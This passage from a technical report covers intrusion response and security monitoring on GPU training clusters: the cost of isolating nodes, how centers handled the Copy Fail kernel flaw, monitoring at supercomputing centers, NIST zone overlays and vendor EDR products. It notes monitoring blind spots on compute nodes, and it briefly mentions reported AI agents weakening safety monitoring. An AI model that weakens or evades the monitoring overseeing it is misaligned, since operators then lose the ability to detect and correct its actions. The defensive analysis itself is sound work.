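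Suppose a job uses 8,192 GPUs, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. If an agent isolates one node at a random moment, the job loses an average of 25 minutes: 15 minutes of unsaved work plus the restart. Across 8,192 GPUs, that is about 3,400 GPU-hours. The suspicious node probably has eight GPUs, so 99.9% of the loss is on other nodes. If the job also has to wait for a 10-minute timeout before restarting, it loses nearly 1,400 more GPU-hours.

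### How certain should an alert be?

Automatic action saves the time an analyst would need to investigate. Let D be the damage an intruder would do in that time, C the cost of interrupting the job, and p the chance that the alert is genuine. If the alert is genuine, the operator probably has to interrupt the job anyway, so automatic action wastes C only on false alarms. It is worthwhile when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

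p > C / (C + D)

The table assumes that C is 3,400 GPU-hours and that an investigation takes 15 minutes. The damage figure for mining is eight GPUs for 15 minutes, or 2 GPU-hours. The other two damage figures are illustrative.

| What the intruder is doing | Damage during the investigation | Certainty needed to stop the job automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Mining on one node | 2 GPU-hours | 99.9% |
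| Spreading to other nodes | Equivalent to 10,000 GPU-hours | 25% |
| Copying out model weights | Equivalent to 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 0.3% |

An operator should almost never stop a large job automatically because of a suspected miner, but even a weak sign of weight theft could justify it. Weak signs are common, though, and a false alarm rate that an office would hardly notice can disrupt a large job. If each node in a 1,024-node job has one false alarm a year that leads to isolation, the job stops about 2.8 times a day and loses roughly 5% of its time.

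Defenders can act on less certain alerts when the response wastes less GPU time. If blocking a node's outside connections wastes 10 GPU-hours on average, it is worthwhile for suspected weight theft even when only one alert in 100,000 is genuine.

### Gentler responses

Operators can block outside connections at the cluster's proxy or firewall, or on a DPU, and leave the training network up. An intruder can then no longer receive commands or send data out, and training continues if it needs nothing from outside. The intruder can still reach storage and other nodes, so this mainly gives defenders time to investigate.

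When a login is stolen, defenders can block just that account. Changing the password isn't enough, because SSH keys may still work and existing sessions and jobs keep running. The operator also has to revoke the keys, end the sessions and cancel queued jobs. DenyRoot kills everything the user runs, which is faster but also stops the training job if the account owns it.

Draining a node tells the scheduler to send it no new jobs and let the current one finish. The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) did this in June 2026 to fix a kernel flaw on all its clusters. According to OSC's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026), login nodes restarted first and running jobs were unaffected. The work began on June 11, and 29 nodes still hadn't restarted on June 17. Six days may be acceptable for a precaution, but it is too long if an attacker is already on the node. A training job can run for weeks, which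 would delay the restart even longer.

For a large job, swapping in a spare node at the next checkpoint is usually better. The operator waits for the checkpoint, stops the job and restarts it without the suspicious node. In the example, the job loses only the 10 minutes of the restart, or about 1,400 GPU-hours, but the intruder gets another 15 minutes on average. The wait is much shorter if the training software can save a checkpoint on request. An intruder with root could tamper with the part of the checkpoint that the node writes, so the operator should also keep an older checkpoint.

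Pausing jobs risks ending some of them. FAS Research Computing's *Notice history* (2026) describes how Harvard's computing service paused its cluster for an emergency scheduler update and then found that a number of jobs had ended. Harvard also upgraded its operating systems over four days in August 2026 without canceling jobs, but warned that jobs spanning several nodes might become unstable during the upgrade because the nodes would have mismatched libraries.

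When administrators know the restart date, they can reserve the nodes so that the scheduler does not start any job that would overlap it. UC Davis' *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) announced such a reservation nine days ahead but warned that the university might still cancel jobs already running.

### Keep the node before rebooting it

A reboot would erase the evidence on a stateless node, so the operator should swap in a spare and leave the suspicious node powered on, connected only to a network for investigators. The investigators can then copy its memory and logs before restarting it. Holding eight GPUs for a day uses 192 GPU-hours, much less than a single interruption of the large job would waste.

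Memory was especially important for Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed on April 29, 2026. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) warned that a disk examination might show no tampering.

### Copy Fail

Linux keeps recently read files in memory, and all programs on a machine share these cached copies. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let any local user gain root by altering the cached copy of a file, such as a program that runs as root. It affected most Linux systems released since 2017. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Theori found it with help from an AI tool.

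According to CERT/CC, an attacker inside a virtual machine can't use the flaw to take over the host. Containers on a bare-metal node don't have this protection. Together AI, which rents out GPUs, warned in *From 732 bytes to nowhere* (2026) that someone in one container could gain root on the host or corrupt programs that other customers were using.

The permanent fix was a new kernel, which normally requires a reboot. Kernel developers had committed the fix on April 1, but most Linux distributions hadn't included it when a working exploit became public on April 29. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) dates the company's first fixed kernel to May 4, five days after the exploit became public.

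The flaw was in a rarely used part of the kernel's encryption interface, so operators could block access to that part while they waited.

| Method | Reboot needed? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unload the faulty module | No | Doesn't work if the code is part of the main kernel |
| Turn the code off with a boot setting | Yes | Ends running jobs |
| Live patch | No | Needs a patch made for the running kernel |
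| eBPF filter on an LSM hook | No | Someone has to write and test a rule for the flaw |
| Install a fixed kernel | Yes | GPU, network and storage drivers must also be ready |

Unloading the module was the simplest option. Together AI chose it partly because long GPU jobs could continue, and did it across its fleet within hours. It also moved the module file so that nothing could load it again, and treated any host that still had the module as unhealthy. It planned to test fixed kernels with its GPU drivers and real workloads before a gradual rollout.

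This method failed on Red Hat's kernels, where the code isn't a separate module. James (2026) relayed a warning about such kernels on a security mailing list the same day the flaw became public. Even so, the University of Tartu's computing center (UTHPC) first recommended a method that didn't work on its Red Hat and SUSE machines, according to its *Possible temporary service interruptions due to Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability*. The center's guide warns that its method for unloading the module fails silently on such systems. Operators should run a harmless test of the interface afterward to check that the command worked.

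A live patch loads a corrected version of the faulty function and redirects the running kernel to it. SUSE told CERT/CC on May 6 that it had released live patches, and CloudLinux offered them through its KernelCare service. A live patch is probably the best option where one exists, because it repairs the flaw without blocking legitimate programs, but there may not be one for a customized kernel on a GPU node.

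### Filtering the flaw with eBPF

RWTH Aachen's filter can block Copy Fail without a reboot by refusing ordinary users access to the affected encryption functions. It logs each refusal, so an attempted attack can also produce an alert. RWTH-HPC warns that some newer versions of Linux's basic command-line tools use the same interface and may need rebuilding.

By default, the filter applies only to user IDs of 1,000 and above. That covers ordinary accounts on most clusters, but not containers whose processes run as root (user ID 0) on the host. An operator who allows such containers would need to change the setting or also block the interface inside them.

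Cloudflare used a similar filter on a much larger fleet. Arges, Zaman and Islam explain in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that engineers found in a staging test that unloading the module would break one of the company's services. Overnight, they drafted an eBPF filter that allowed only approved programs to use the interface. Before turning it on, they used another eBPF tool to check which programs were using the interface across hundreds of thousands of servers. The filter was in place by the evening of April 30, about a day after disclosure, and restarts with patched kernels resumed on May 4.

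Cloudflare's behavioral detection also flagged the exploit without a new rule, within minutes of engineers trying it internally. This is good evidence that an endpoint sensor can catch an attack on a previously unknown flaw, although Cloudflare ran the test itself and its servers are more regular than those in a research cluster.

None of these methods removes an intruder who has already used the flaw. Arges and colleagues searched logs from the 48 hours before disclosure and found no sign of an attack. But the fix had been public since April 1, and a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from it weeks before disclosure. An operator with longer log storage should search back to at least April 1.

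### What computing centers did

Most academic centers closed their login nodes first. They differed more in what they did with running jobs.

Jobs at EPFL in Lausanne continued while staff examined logs and waited for patches, according to SCITAS's *Security Incident* (2026). New users were kept out, but a malicious program inside a running job could still have exploited the flaw.

Harvard started the same way, then announced the next day that it had to restart every node and end all unfinished jobs, according to IsDown's *Login and OOD node access restricted due to serious security issue* (2026), which copied the university's notices. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) says staff there also chose to reboot immediately, killing all running jobs, rather than remain exposed.

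According to Pingoru's *Georgia Tech IT incident* (2026), Georgia Tech shut down three clusters with nearly 2,000 compute nodes and refunded the canceled jobs on two of them. The shutdown began at 3 p.m. on April 30, and the last cluster returned about 21 hours later. The clusters lost up to roughly 40,000 node-hours, not counting unsaved work.

The academic example closest to an AI training cluster is at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich. LRZ's *Unscheduled Maintenance, 30 Apr 2026* (2026) reports that the center ended every job on its AI Systems and reopened the systems after eight hours. A week later, LRZ's *AI Systems Resume Operations* (2026) reported that the center had again ended every job and closed the systems, this time for 16 hours, because of a new security advisory. Both times, the center planned a further maintenance window for the permanent patches.

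In Norway, three supercomputers were back in production about eight hours after the incident began (Sigma2, *Security incident, copy.fail*, 2026). The University of Wisconsin's CHTC shut everything down on the morning of April 30 and expected to stay offline through at least the next day (CHTC, 2026).

| Operator | Running jobs | Length of the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Continued | None reported; module disabled within hours |
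| UTHPC | Possible interruptions | About 7 hours |
| LRZ | All ended | 8 hours |
| Sigma2 | Some possibly interrupted | About 8 hours for the supercomputers |
| Harvard | Continued at first, then ended | About 16 hours |
| Georgia Tech | All ended | About 21 hours |

The universities may not have overreacted, even though Together AI got a better result. Many academic clusters use Red Hat's operating system or a close copy, where unloading the module didn't work. They also let thousands of people run their own code, and any one of those accounts could have been enough for an attack. EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026), from the security group of a European federation of computing centers, gave sites until May 13 to patch, apply a mitigation or shut down the affected services. Sites that missed the deadline risked suspension. The advisory listed an eBPF filter from the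 physics laboratory CERN as an alternative to rebooting, so some of these centers could probably have kept jobs running if they had already tested such a filter.

### When the next flaw arrives

Copy Fail was one of several similar emergencies. On May 11, TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026) described the third serious Linux flaw of its kind in three weeks, and the Hamburg university closed its cluster for about a week. The University of Innsbruck's *LEO & LCC3* (2026) reports a much smaller disruption from Dirty Frag, another of these flaws. The university disabled logins for just over four hours on May 8 and lost no jobs.

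Temporary security fixes can disrupt debugging and jobs. On May 17, Singapore's national supercomputing center (NSCC) applied Red Hat's recommended protection against the flaw CVE-2026-46333. NSCC's *MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* (2026) warned that debuggers might no longer attach to running programs. Jobs using one vendor's communication library would also have failed or hung if the center hadn't turned off a faster way of moving data within a node. Nvidia's NCCL, the library most GPU training uses, was unaffected. RWTH Aachen's filter for the same flaw blocks a narrower set of operations, so most debugging should still work.

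A new kernel can also be ready before the drivers that depend on it. TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026) says that a patched kernel for the Hamburg cluster was ready for testing on July 8, but the cluster also needed a Lustre file system update. All nodes were available again on July 20. In August, TUHH's *HPC Back to Stable Operation* (2026) reported that staff were still waiting for an official Lustre update for newer Red Hat versions and were building the software themselves.

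Some flaws have no quick fix. For one kernel flaw, EGI SVG (2026) found no mitigation except denying access altogether. RWTH Aachen closed its cluster for 55 hours in October 2026 because of security issues that staff couldn't mitigate at short notice, according to its *RWTH High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2026).

Defenders can block access to a cluster without ending every job. During an emergency in July 2026, NHR@FAU (2026), a German national computing center, closed logins, killed interactive jobs and stopped new jobs from starting, but tried to keep existing batch jobs running. Its staff built their own patched kernel and had most systems back within about two days. On a cluster that runs only one company's reviewed training code, blocking access this way is a reasonable first response to a flaw that only a local user can exploit. Letting jobs continue is much harder to justify once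 there is evidence that an intruder is already inside.

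## How do supercomputing centers monitor their compute nodes?

Supercomputing centers mostly monitor their compute nodes lightly, though they monitor login and management nodes closely. Wilson's 2020 description of compute nodes as "the soft underbelly of a supercomputer" still largely fits. Compute nodes typically send system logs and performance data to a central server, and some centers also check the nodes' configuration. CSCS in Switzerland and three large US centers have publicly described their monitoring, and none reports running a full endpoint agent across its compute nodes.

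### Why login nodes come first

An outsider normally has to go through a login node to reach the rest of the system. At CSCS, as Holanda Rusu shows, users connect by SSH with multi-factor authentication, reach a login node and submit a job, which runs on the compute nodes. Sensors on a few dozen login nodes can therefore record nearly every user's login, while covering the compute nodes would take thousands of sensors.

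Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* calls for staff to collect and review logs from login nodes, schedulers and management interfaces, but doesn't list compute nodes. UC San Diego's *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning* requires EDR on desktops and general-purpose servers, but owners of high-performance systems can seek an exemption where the software degrades performance. An exemption seems reasonable if the owner has measured the slowdown and can explain what will replace the EDR software. Otherwise, thousands of nodes could go unmonitored because of a slowdown that nobody has confirmed.

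Data volume is another reason to monitor compute nodes lightly. If 10,000 nodes each produce ten 500-byte log records a second, the central server receives about 4.3 TB a day, which a large center can store. If a sensor on each node instead recorded 5,000 file openings a second, the total would be about 2.2 petabytes (PB) a day. *Monitoring HPC Security at LLNL* (Lee, 2024) lists about 2 PB of hard-disk space for one of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's log systems, so these records would fill it in less than a day.

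The software on compute nodes also varies a lot. Wilson's nodes had eight versions of one compiler, two of another and five of Nvidia's CUDA libraries, so false alarms would be a problem there too.

### What gets past the login nodes

An intruder with a stolen SSH key could log in and submit a job containing a kernel exploit. The login node would record a valid user submitting an ordinary job. The exploit would then run on a compute node, where no sensor would record the switch to root.

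Guo and colleagues explain that, on most supercomputers, the operating system of each node that mounts a shared file system enforces access to the files. An intruder with root access to one node can therefore bypass those checks and may be able to read other users' training data or checkpoints.

Malware can also arrive without a stolen account. If a researcher installs a poisoned software package, the login node may record only a download, and the malicious code may not run until the job starts. Login-node monitoring would also miss a cryptocurrency miner inside a normal-looking job and an intruder who moves between compute nodes over RDMA.

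Some evidence still exists outside the compute node. The scheduler records who submitted the job and which nodes it used, and network logs may show where data went. These records can help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they are much less likely to reveal one in progress.

### CSCS: about 30 login nodes

CSCS has published the most detailed account of this approach. Its main system, Alps, has more than 4,000 nodes (Zambrino, 2025, *400 Gbps Observability*). Staff divide Alps into virtual clusters, or vClusters, each with its own login nodes, compute nodes and software. These are logical divisions of bare-metal hardware and don't use a hypervisor.

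The center used to have one operating system image for all nodes and a single outer boundary. It ran host-based intrusion detection on the entry servers, and Basso says central audit logs covered most scenarios. Now each vCluster runs its own software, so a flaw may affect one vCluster and not its neighbor.

CSCS calls its monitoring approach "agent-light". It wanted little or no added jitter on compute nodes, and its small security team had to manage a large fleet. The team therefore packaged its tools as a module that installs automatically when staff create a vCluster. In Basso's example, the login node gets this security module, while the compute nodes get a "node validator". In production, the module covers about 30 login nodes in roughly 11 vClusters, or less than 1% of the nodes in Alps.

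The module installs two agents. One supports Tenable's vulnerability scanner, which finds software with known flaws. The other is Wazuh, an open-source agent that looks for repeated password guessing over SSH, changed files and unusual processes. Wazuh sends events to a central system where analysts can search them and combine them with data from other tools. Alerts can go directly to the team that runs the affected vCluster, since that team probably knows best whether an unusual program should be running there.

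CSCS tunes the rules for each vCluster because a single baseline would produce too many false alarms on some and miss problems on others. A file that should never change on one vCluster may change every day on another. Tuning each vCluster separately takes more work than using a common rule set, although the automated installation saves some of that work.

Basso reports that the Wazuh agent uses about 1–2% of CPU, which could mean one to three cores of a 128-core node or only 1–2% of a single core. Either load is probably acceptable on a login node, where people edit files and compile code. The figure doesn't show that Wazuh would be acceptable on compute nodes, because average CPU use is a poor guide to how much a background program slows a synchronized job.

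### Compliance tests as a form of monitoring

CSCS also uses ReFrame, a testing framework its engineers already used for other purposes, to check whether its systems' settings comply with security standards. *Experimenting With Security Compliance Checking Using ReFrame* (Holanda Rusu, Basso and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,200 of these checks. They cover standards from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, along with CSCS's own rules.

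One ReFrame test confirms in three lines of Python that the `root` group owns `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux system's accounts. The same check takes more than a dozen lines of XML and a separate questionnaire in the format that security tools commonly use. Because ReFrame's version is shorter, the engineers who run a vCluster can write and correct their own tests instead of waiting for the security team.

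A failed test may reveal a mistake or an intrusion, since an attacker sometimes has to weaken a setting to keep access. ReFrame tests could suit compute nodes well because staff can run them between jobs without slowing training. But they check only chosen settings at one moment, so they will miss an intruder who reads data without changing those settings.

The tests have drawbacks too. Holanda Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that many people consider compliance checks "security theatre". Adding security checks to a simple software pipeline increased it from four jobs to 16, and the team considered splitting the checks for auditd alone into 114 jobs. In May 2025, the team couldn't share the tests with other centers because it hadn't decided whether to keep them all in one place or maintain separate versions for each project.

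### What CSCS still plans

CSCS plans to add eBPF to its security module, though it's unclear from Basso's slides whether this module is DenyRoot, the center's own tool for blocking unauthorized credential changes. It also wants to combine Wazuh's events with records from storage, the network and the systems that manage Kubernetes. That could reduce the monitoring gap on compute nodes, because a large file transfer might stand out in storage and network records even without an agent on the node.

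Audit logs are difficult to collect and analyze in the current architecture, according to a backup slide in Basso's talk. The slide also mentions work on moving to OpenCHAMI, the newer provisioning system that Los Alamos uses.

Network monitoring also has limits at CSCS. In *Cybersecurity at the Speed of HPC*, Zambrino (2025) lists minimizing the performance impact and monitoring a very broad range of systems among the main challenges. Zambrino also warns that critical weaknesses remain in analyzing large data flows in real time. Combining more records will therefore help investigators before it helps stop a fast theft.

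### Livermore, Los Alamos and NERSC

Three US centers collect far more from their clusters than login records, but mostly without full endpoint agents.

At Livermore, home of the El Capitan supercomputer, cluster nodes send logs to a central system. Staff search the logs with two commercial products, Splunk and Elastic, and have dashboards for SSH logins, firewall traffic and operating system versions. Elastic also sells an endpoint agent, Elastic Defend, which Lee listed in May 2024 only as something to explore, along with anomaly detection and more automated alerts.

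In Lee's example of a problem with auditd logs, search time rises from 1.25 seconds for one day of records to 42 seconds for about ten weeks. That is fast enough for an investigation but could be too slow for a rule that has to run every few seconds.

Livermore worked with DISA on a security baseline for TOSS, the Linux-based operating system on its clusters. Livermore and DISA started from the baseline for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and changed the parts that didn't suit a supercomputer. The TOSS version doesn't require a list of allowed programs, because users develop software on the system. It also allows 256 simultaneous sessions, up from 10.

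*Managing HPC Security at LANL using Splunk and Nessus* (Shrader, 2024) describes how Los Alamos collects system, scheduler and network logs and vulnerability scans in Splunk. A security panel shows alerts when failed logins, logins by invalid users or illegal attempts to gain privileges pass a threshold. The panel is usually empty, so the operators who already watch the machines around the clock can monitor it and call security staff when an alert appears.

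This is an efficient use of a small team, but the thresholds mainly detect noisy attackers. Someone with a valid stolen key doesn't cause failed logins, and a kernel exploit may gain privileges without a failed attempt.

Los Alamos also uses agents for Tenable's Nessus scanner. Administrators can start a scan from a button in Splunk, see which settings or packages need attention, and request an exception for a flaw they can't patch. Shrader doesn't say how many compute nodes have the agent. On those that do, operators could schedule scans between jobs.

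Livermore's decision to use Elastic partly followed conversations with staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who had moved at least some of their work from Splunk to Elastic. Centers have since discussed coordinating on topics including eBPF rules, audit settings and a list of the events most worth recording, according to *60 Security Professionals Walk Into A Room* (Lee, 2025), a summary of a meeting of US supercomputer security staff. Shared rules would be valuable because each center otherwise has to find out for itself which events are practical to collect.

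The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, which runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, collects its operational data with a platform called Omni. *Operating End-to-End HPC Data Center Observability at Scale* (Romanus and Lalli, 2026) reports that Omni manages millions of metrics and log entries a second, from CPU and GPU measurements to readings of wildfire smoke particles. Collecting this data takes hundreds of monitoring nodes and 17 Kubernetes clusters.

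Romanus and Lalli present Omni as a tool for running the center, not for detecting intruders. Its GPU measurements could help with security, for instance by revealing a job that uses much more GPU time than expected, but they would not show which program on the node was responsible.

European guidance has also concentrated on login access. *Security in an evolving European HPC Ecosystem* (Pleiter, Varrette and colleagues, 2021) was written after security incidents had severely disrupted several of Europe's large supercomputers. It recommends turning off password logins and direct root logins over SSH, limiting login attempts and monitoring SSH traffic. It considers the fast networks between compute nodes less exposed because they are internal, which is true for an outsider but much less so for an intruder who already controls a node.

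### NIST's four zones

In NIST SP 800-223, Guo and colleagues model the usual layout of a supercomputer as four zones, so that operators can protect each one differently. NIST then adapted its general catalog of security controls to these zones in an "overlay", SP 800-234. The first public draft of this overlay, *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), ranks the zones by how much logging they should get.

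| Zone | What it contains | Who can log in | Logging priority in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Scheduler, configurations, system images and logs | Administrators | Highest |
| Access | Login, file-transfer and web portal nodes | All authorized users | Second |
| Data storage | Shared file systems and archives | Administrators | Lowest |
| Computing | Compute nodes | Administrators, and users on nodes the scheduler has assigned to them | Lowest |

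Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final overlay in May 2026. Like the draft, it adds guidance to 60 controls from NIST's "moderate" security baseline. The draft's wording is useful for understanding the approach, but operators who have to comply should follow the final text.

The draft doesn't exempt compute nodes from malware protection, but it lets operators adapt that protection to each zone if it slows the system or puts its mission at risk. It calls real-time scanning of processes the most effective approach. It says regular scans of large file systems are often infeasible, partly because many compute nodes could scan the same shared files. It also relies on malware protection on users' own computers, which helps against an infected laptop but not against a package that a user downloads directly to the cluster.

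In their earlier guide, Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node may amount to root on the whole system, which is hard to reconcile with giving compute nodes a low logging priority. On a cluster where this is true, a successful attack on a compute node is as serious as one on a management node. According to the draft, cutting records of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting other records, which partly addresses the problem. The best compromise is probably to record every change of privileges on compute nodes and leave out most file openings and network events.

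According to the draft, many nodes may also log the same event, which wastes storage. Operators can remove the duplicates, but they should keep a count of the nodes that reported each event, because a program that appears on only one node is more suspicious.

Operators need to respond especially quickly to log system failures on clusters with diskless nodes, because these nodes can't store records locally while the central system is down. An intruder could exploit this by disabling the log server first, so operators should treat its outage as a possible attack.

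The integrity checks in the draft cover system software and firmware but not programs that users install themselves. A node can therefore pass the checks while running a malicious job.

Scanning for known flaws is easier. According to the draft, scanning one compute node may be enough if the nodes are identical, and scanning one copy of the image is sufficient if they are diskless. Neither scan would reveal a change an intruder made on another node, so operators still need to check for drift.

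### NIST's draft for AI data centers

In July 2026, NIST extended this work to AI data centers in SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The draft keeps the four zones, but Guo and Tomlinson expect more monitoring, logging and anomaly detection than on a supercomputer, because the data and models are more valuable, and more people and services may use them.

The draft calls for operators to monitor how tenants use the system, who reads data and models, and how processes communicate with one another. The last two would be hard to monitor properly without some records from the compute nodes. For example, a storage server can often identify the node that read a checkpoint, but usually not the program that did. But the draft doesn't recommend an endpoint agent, list the events a node should record or set a limit on overhead.

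Guo and Tomlinson's paper is more specific about layers below the operating system. It ranks firmware attacks among the most significant threats and lists known problems with management controllers, including leaked passwords and flaws that allow full remote control. It recommends a hardware root of trust, a fixed component such as a TPM that checks software before it runs. It also warns that GPUs, their firmware and their drivers often lack enough monitoring, but doesn't name a tool that would provide it.

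According to the draft, hardware in a large AI data center fails daily and sometimes hourly, so when an intruder stops a sensor, the monitoring team may mistake it for another hardware failure. The team therefore needs to compare gaps in sensor data with the scheduler's health records. If a node is still running its job but its sensor has stopped reporting, a hardware failure is less likely.

NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. The draft says that AI data center security lacks established standards, so it mainly lists problems for operators to consider rather than requirements to meet.

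### Why an AI company might choose differently

AI companies differ from supercomputing centers in who runs code on their nodes and what an intruder could steal.

| | Research supercomputer | Rented GPU cluster | AI company's own training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs code | Many outside researchers | Commercial tenants | A limited number of staff and their automated tools |
| How varied the code is | Very | Depends on the tenant | Less, especially on production nodes |
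| Main concern | Stolen accounts and users gaining root | One tenant reaching another, or leaving malicious firmware behind | Insiders or stolen staff accounts copying weights |
| Most useful monitoring | Logins and privilege changes | Firmware, networks and the boundary between tenants | Access to weights, unexpected programs and outgoing data |

A research center has to assume that attackers will compromise some of its thousands of accounts. Because its users run such varied code, its staff can reasonably focus on logins, attempts to gain root and rapid patching.

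A company that rents out bare-metal servers has less control over them. A tenant may have root and could remove the provider's agent, or might object to it because it could read private data and model weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which tenants want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator must defend the data center against malicious tenants and their code. They also warn that bare-metal rental can give an attacker enough access to tamper with a server's firmware. The provider therefore has good reason to monitor from the network and check firmware before the next tenant arrives.

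On a cluster that an AI company uses only for its own training, fewer people need access and the jobs are more alike, so a sensor can use stricter rules. The company also has much more to lose from a single theft. But many insiders have legitimate access to the systems a thief would use, so monitoring logins alone would miss some of the most serious cases. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as possible insiders too, because agents can act on their own with the access staff give them.

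These differences strengthen the case for host monitoring at AI companies. A research center that loses 1% of its computing time to a sensor gets many doubtful alerts in return. For the same loss, an AI company could get fewer and better alerts, and use them to protect something far more expensive.

Public evidence of what monitoring AI companies run is patchy. Meta's talks on BpfJailer and MetArmor describe eBPF sensors and access controls across much of its infrastructure, which goes well beyond what CSCS reports for its compute nodes. But Meta gives no overhead figures for training nodes and doesn't say which sensor functions run on them during a large job. Together AI's account of its response to Copy Fail describes a check for one flaw, not continuous monitoring. OpenAI's reports of agents weakening its safety monitoring are about supervising AI agents and don't describe the sensors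 on its training nodes.

Companies have some reason to keep these details private, because a list of the events they record would help an intruder avoid triggering them. They could publish overhead measurements without that risk, as CSCS has done for DenyRoot. A similar test by an AI company on thousands of GPUs would be more useful to other operators than a description of the company's rules.

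## What can be bought for GPU clusters, and how well has it been tested?

A company without Meta's engineers will probably buy its monitoring. Vendors now offer several kinds of product for GPU clusters, many of them the same products they sell for ordinary Linux servers. None appears to have a published measurement of how much it slows a multi-node training job.

### What is on sale

Among general EDR suites, CrowdStrike's Falcon has the best public record on GPU servers. CoreWeave, which rents out cloud GPUs, installs it with a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes feature that starts one copy of a container on every node. According to an undated customer story from CrowdStrike, Falcon's sensor protects the node and every container on it, including those run by CoreWeave's customers.

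Container runtime tools focus on what running containers do. Sysdig markets one for Nvidia-based AI systems. It looks for unusual processes, unexpected outgoing connections and misused privileges. ARMO sells a similar eBPF sensor. CyberSecTools' product directory entry *AI EdgeLabs Platform* describes an agent for GPU clusters that combines eBPF and Falco with packet inspection. The agent works without a cloud connection, which suits compute nodes with no route to the internet. But it inspects at most 50 gigabits per second on each node, an eighth of what a single 400-gigabit network card can carry.

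Amazon's GuardDuty is an example of a cloud provider's own agent. It uses eBPF to record process starts, file access and network connections, and Amazon analyzes the records. The agent logs in with the identity of an Amazon server, so it seems of little use on a company's own hardware. AWS's *Prerequisites for Amazon EKS cluster support* lists Amazon's Graviton chips as the supported Arm processors, so customers with Nvidia's Grace would have to ask whether it is supported.

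Sandfly scans Linux servers without a permanent agent. According to Risky Business' *Sandfly Security*, it connects to each server over SSH, runs a temporary scanning program and then deletes it. Sandfly Security says this works on a new kernel from the day it is released, because the scanner doesn't touch the kernel. Operators could scan between jobs, but they would miss anything that had left no trace by the time of the scan. The scanning servers also hold SSH access to every node, which makes them an attractive target.

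Eclypsium's monitor checks firmware and settings on GPUs, servers, management controllers and network devices. Eclypsium says customers can use it between training runs without needing a forensic agent on every node. Firmware seldom changes, so checking it only between runs misses much less than collecting process records only between runs would.

| Product type | Where it runs | What it covers | Bare metal? | Stated CPU and memory use |
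|---|---|---|---|---|
| General EDR (Falcon) | On every node | Processes, files, connections and containers | Yes, on supported kernels | None found |
| Container runtime tool (ARMO) | On every node | Container activity, through the kernel | Yes, on supported kernels | 1–2.5% of CPU, about 1% of memory |
| Cloud provider's agent (GuardDuty) | On every node | Processes, files and connections | Apparently only Amazon's servers | At most one CPU core and 1 GB under Kubernetes |
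| Agentless scanner (Sandfly) | Briefly on each node | The node's state during a scan | Yes, with SSH access | None found |
| Firmware monitor (Eclypsium) | No forensic agent on every node | Firmware, settings and hardware identity | Yes | None found |

Some GPU clouds also supply security with the servers. *CrowdStrike expands Nvidia AI security with new tie-ups* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported a deal to connect Falcon with the AI cloud of Nebius, another company that rents out GPUs. Customers of such services should ask whether the agent can kill processes, because killing a training worker on a false alarm could stop the whole job. The ability is useful against malware, and CoreWeave's security chief, Matt Bellingeri, praised Falcon for often killing processes before staff could reach their keyboards.

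### What vendors have measured

Operators need a measurement of a security agent during a multi-node GPU job that states who ran the test, the number of GPUs and the statistic used. Six web searches, three preprint searches and one news search found none for any agent. One could still exist, because the searches didn't cover current product documents for SentinelOne, Microsoft Defender, Wiz or Sysdig, and vendors may share results privately with customers.

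Among the commercial products, CrowdStrike's Falcon comes closest to having been tested on GPU clusters, in a trial by CoreWeave. The company installed the agent on 10% of its worker nodes, and its engineering chief, Peter Salanki, reported "no impact to performance". CoreWeave then installed it on the remaining worker nodes within three weeks. CrowdStrike's *Securing the Generative AI Boom* instead describes the trial as running on "a test cluster", which may or may not mean the same machines.

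Neither account gives the number of nodes, the workload or any step times. The trial is good evidence that Falcon can run on a GPU cloud without customers complaining, but weak evidence about large training jobs, where each machine has to wait for many others. The customer story's examples of CoreWeave's work are pixel streaming, the metaverse and visual effects, which often don't require that.

Testing an agent on a tenth of the nodes can also miss most of the slowdown. In the earlier worked example, with synchronization every 10 ms, pauses slowed the job by 1.9% when they occurred on 100 nodes and by 12.6% when they occurred on all 1,000. A trial on 100 nodes would therefore have shown less than a sixth of the full slowdown.

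AWS's *Measure cluster performance impact of Amazon GuardDuty EKS Agent* reports a four-second trace of the agent, taken while an application set off security findings. The agent's eBPF programs ran 525 times, at about 2 microseconds each, and took just over 1 ms in total, or 0.025% of one core. At 5,000 events per second, the same programs would use about 1% of a core. The trace leaves out the user-space part of the agent, which adds details and sends the records, and it didn't involve a GPU job.

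GuardDuty's resource limits are more useful for planning memory than for predicting delays. For another type of installation, AWS's *Prerequisites for ECS-EC2 Bottlerocket support* gives a cap of 10% of the server's virtual CPUs, so the agent could use up to 19 on a server with 192. The cap doesn't determine which cores the agent interrupts or when.

Other vendors' figures are harder to compare. The 1–2.5% figure for ARMO's product comes from ARMO itself. Sandfly Security says it has seen agents use from 5% to over 30% of CPU, but it sells a competing product. In *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA*, TrendAI claims no GPU or host CPU overhead for a product that runs on the network card, though competition for memory remains.

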